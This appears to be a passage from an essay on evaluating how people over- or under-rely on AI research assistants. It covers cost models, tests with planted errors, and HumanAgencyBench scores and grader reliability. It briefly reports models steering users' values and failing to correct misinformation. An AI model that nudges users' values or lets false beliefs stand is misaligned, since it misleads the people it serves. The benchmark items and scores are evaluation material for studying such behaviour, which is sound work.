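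Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on reviewing AI plans, people considered the "what if" exercise more helpful than looking for assumptions, although the "what if" group accepted faulty work most often. Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure, since Claude's users tended to approve of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings are still worth collecting because they may help predict whether people will keep using a tool.

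A single score for "appropriate reliance" can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. With explanations, people followed correct advice more often but were no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice.

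### Two designs and a break-even cost

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Design A shows its conclusion with links to the evidence. Design B does the same, but first makes users write down their own reading of the evidence. Assume that users who reject a wrong answer find the correct one half the time, and that users who reject a right answer always end up wrong.

| | Design A | Design B |
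|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 8 |
| Overreliance rate | 75% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 12.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected and corrected | 2.5 | 6 |
| **Correct final answers** | **78.5** | **76** |
| Errors accepted from the assistant | 15 | 8 |
| Other errors | 6.5 | 16 |

Design B nearly halves overreliance, yet its users make more mistakes. Whether it is the better design depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let an error accepted from the assistant cost *w* times as much as any other error. The total cost is 15*w* + 6.5 for design A and 8*w* + 16 for design B, so B is better when

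7*w* > 9.5, that is, when *w* is greater than about 1.36.

A user who accepted everything would make 20 errors, all of them the assistant's, for a weighted total of 20*w*. If all errors are equally bad, she does better than the users of either design, and this remains true until *w* reaches 1.3. Design A is the best of the three only when *w* is between 1.3 and 1.36. Anyone who prefers either design to accepting everything therefore has to argue that accepted errors are worse than other errors, or that the design has some other benefit, such as preserving skill.

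The break-even point also depends on what happens after a user rejects a wrong answer. If she then finds the correct one in a share *k* of cases, B is better when *w* is greater than 1.86 − *k*. With *k* = 0.9, B is better even if all errors are equally bad. Helping users find the right answer after they reject a wrong one can therefore matter as much as persuading them to reject it.

A more accurate assistant makes design B harder to justify, for the same reason as in the earlier formula for checking. If both groups kept their overreliance and underreliance rates but the assistant was right on 95 questions, the break-even point would rise from 1.36 to about 4.6.

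### When an accepted error costs more

Accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a correct one, partly because many people use the same assistant. If 100 researchers make different mistakes about a drug, the mistakes may partly cancel out in a later review. But if all 100 accept the same misreading of a trial, the review will find agreement, and a reviewer who uses the same assistant may accept the misreading too. The other reason is that a researcher who rejects a correct answer may look for more evidence and accept the answer later.

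In other cases, accepting an error does little harm. If the assistant writes faulty code that crashes at once, the user loses a few minutes. Sometimes rejecting a right answer is worse than accepting a wrong one, as when a doctor dismisses the assistant's correct warning that two drugs interact dangerously. In that case *w* is less than 1, and a design that encourages doubt could injure patients.

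Schemmer and colleagues also think it matters ethically whether an AI talked someone out of a correct answer or she would have been wrong without it. Suppose users would have been wrong on their own in 10 of the 15 cases where they accepted design A's errors. The assistant failed to help in those 10 cases, but it caused the mistake only in the other 5. An evaluator who gives extra weight to harm caused by the assistant should apply that weight only to those 5.

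Like the earlier threshold for declaring a drug harmful, *w* is partly a value judgment. The evaluator should set it for each type of error before seeing the results, then report the break-even point so readers with different values can reach their own conclusions.

### A test with planted errors

An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time makes about two mistakes in 100 answers, too few to measure how often users catch them. The evaluator can instead plant errors. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest three kinds, which in the dementia review might look like this:

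| Planted flaw | Example | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The background says the trial lasted five years, when it lasted two | She corrects the figure or keeps it out of her conclusion |
| Unsupported citation | A real paper on blood sugar appears as evidence about memory | She removes or replaces it |
| Flawed recommendation | The assistant advises combining the trial with the observational studies as though they were equally reliable | She changes the plan and can say why |

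Specialists should first agree that each planted flaw is a flaw. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people listed uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions. The researchers considered ten of the suggestions impossible, including "Screwing in loose screws", which a bent paperclip might be able to do. The instructions also told participants that they could copy suggestions without penalty, so they had little reason to check them.

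Some tasks should contain no errors. Ghosh and colleagues left two of their five tasks clean, which let them count how often people rejected sound work. Without clean tasks, a user who distrusted everything would get a perfect score. Many evaluators neglect this kind of underreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

Planting too many errors would distort the test in another way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI whose error rate they set at 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. A test in which a third of the answers are wrong will therefore probably underestimate how readily people accept a good assistant's rare errors. It is better to plant one to three errors in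 a long session and recruit more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, a study needs about 385 judgments of planted errors per group. With three errors per person, that is about 130 people per group, and probably more because one person's judgments tend to be alike.

The participants should include doctoral students, mid-career researchers and senior specialists, with separate results for each group. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that early-career researchers may not yet know enough to recognise a bad answer. An average across groups could hide the fact that a design helps specialists but makes students perform worse. There is little evidence on this, since 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited novices.

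Within each career stage, the evaluator randomly assigns people to three groups. One uses the new design, another uses the same model without restrictions, and the third uses the unrestricted model but has to wait before submitting. The wait should equal the extra time that the new design takes. If the waiting group catches as many errors as the group using the new design, the designer can drop the questions and forms.

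Recordings of what people do on screen can help explain the results. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people. Participants could check a quiz against common sense, a summary against the given text, and a travel plan against outside sources. People who relied less on the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Heavier reliance went with copying whole sections, and some of the people who relied more hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the false information. An evaluator therefore shouldn't count a follow-up question as a successful check.

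At least ten days later, everyone should judge new material without the assistant, as in the Althea experiment. The evaluator can then follow some research groups in their normal work. Celik and Al-Hashimi would examine the groups' decision records to see when people skip a check and whether they return to claims they deferred. They would also have independent experts judge whether the decisions were defensible.

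### HumanAgencyBench

A trial like this takes months, so developers also want a quick test of the model. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users to test models for six behaviours it associates with human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting on her surroundings. The table gives average scores for 25 models released up to August 2025, and for the eight from Anthropic.

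| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | All 25 models | Anthropic's eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | 24% | 28% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42% | 25% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph of facts | 40% | 45% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision for her | 39% | 59% |
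| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 34% | 37% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33% | 57% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault on a list. For example, a reply loses 7 points if it gives the final answer to a student who asked for guidance without the answer.

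Anthropic's models did best overall but worst of the five developers on avoiding value manipulation, because they tended to steer users towards the conventional choice. This may not always be a fault, since a good adviser might mention how much a palindrome will cost. Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for the Claude 3.5 models to 13% and 24% for two Claude 4 models.

Correcting misinformation is the most relevant of the six for a research assistant because it closely resembles the test with a planted false premise. The typical reply neither mentioned nor repeated the false statement. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 85%.

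Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 on a smaller set of 600 messages. They compared the models' scores without a system prompt, with one telling them to support the user's autonomy, and with one telling them to answer directly and avoid unnecessary caveats or questions. Here are the scores for five of the nine.

| Model | No system prompt | Support autonomy | Answer directly |
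|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 79% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 47% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 41% | 25% |

The autonomy prompt tells the model not to take control of important decisions or manipulate the user's values, so a higher score partly shows that the model follows instructions. The difference between the autonomy and direct prompts averaged 30 points for deferring decisions but 3 for correcting misinformation. A designer can apparently get a model to hand back a decision by asking it to, but these prompts did little to make models point out false statements.

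### Objections to model graders

A model that grades other models may share their blind spots. Sturgeon and colleagues had three more models grade most of the replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Overall agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, but it varied by behaviour. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.93 on deferring decisions and 0.63 on encouraging learning. All four graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, so it is unlikely that o3 simply favoured its own developer's models. However, models trained on similar data could still agree because they share the same biases.

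Comparing the grader with people does little to validate it. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 was closer to the consensus than most individuals, but a consensus among people who disagree this much is a weak standard. Sturgeon and colleagues would like professional educators to assess the learning replies, which would be a better test.

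Even a perfect grader would still apply a debatable list of faults. For example, an experienced user may prefer a reasonable guess to a clarifying question, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The messages are also single turns that a model wrote, so they provide as little evidence about long conversations as OpenAI's Model Spec tests do.

The benchmark also measures only the assistant's replies, not what people do with them. An assistant could earn full marks for leaving a decision to someone who then decides badly. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the score as a target. An evaluator can use the score to spot a change between two versions of a model, then test how that change affects people.

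### Slow work, abandonment and switching

A design can do well in a trial and still fail once people are free to stop using it, partly because it is slow. Suppose users need one minute per question with design A and three with design B. In 100 minutes, A's users would get 78.5 answers right and B's about 25. The slower design may be worth using for a decision about patients, but not for sorting search results. Extra thought doesn't have to feel like a burden, though. Ghosh and colleagues found that looking for assumptions did not increase the mental workload people reported.

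Timing matters as well as effort. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested features that deliberately slow a conversation and found that fixed ones sometimes only frustrated people, because the value of an interruption depended on what the user was trying to do.

Users may also stop paying attention to the assistant. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which radiologists disengaged from an AI's input because reconciling it with their own judgment took too much effort. The paper suggests letting the AI stay silent on some cases. Doing so made confident users more receptive to its advice, but it could put off users who felt less expert and wanted continuous guidance. A single policy may therefore drive away one group or the other.

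Others switch to a less careful tool. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a participating professor said in an interview that students used the course's practice exam extensively, but that for weekly assignments, "students just use their own AI tools". TechSpot's *OpenAI's ChatGPT study mode aims to curb student cheating and boost learning* notes that students can easily switch within the same product, by leaving study mode and asking the ordinary chatbot for the answer.

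A trial that counts only the people who finish could make a design look better than it is, because the people who leave may be the ones it was meant to help. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers using AI to generate ideas in low-stakes work, suggests this could happen. The participants who trusted the AI too much were the least willing to accept friction that slowed them down. One of them pasted the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, and rejected the version with friction outright.

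An evaluator can avoid that by counting everyone who started and recording which tools they end up using. In the invented comparison, suppose an accepted error is three times as harmful as any other error. Design A then has a harm score of 51.5 per 100 questions, and design B has a score of 40. Suppose also that some of B's users leave for a chatbot that is right on only 70 of 100 questions, and that they accept all its answers, which gives a score of 90. If more than 23% of B's users leave, design B does more harm than design A, even though it works better for everyone who stays.
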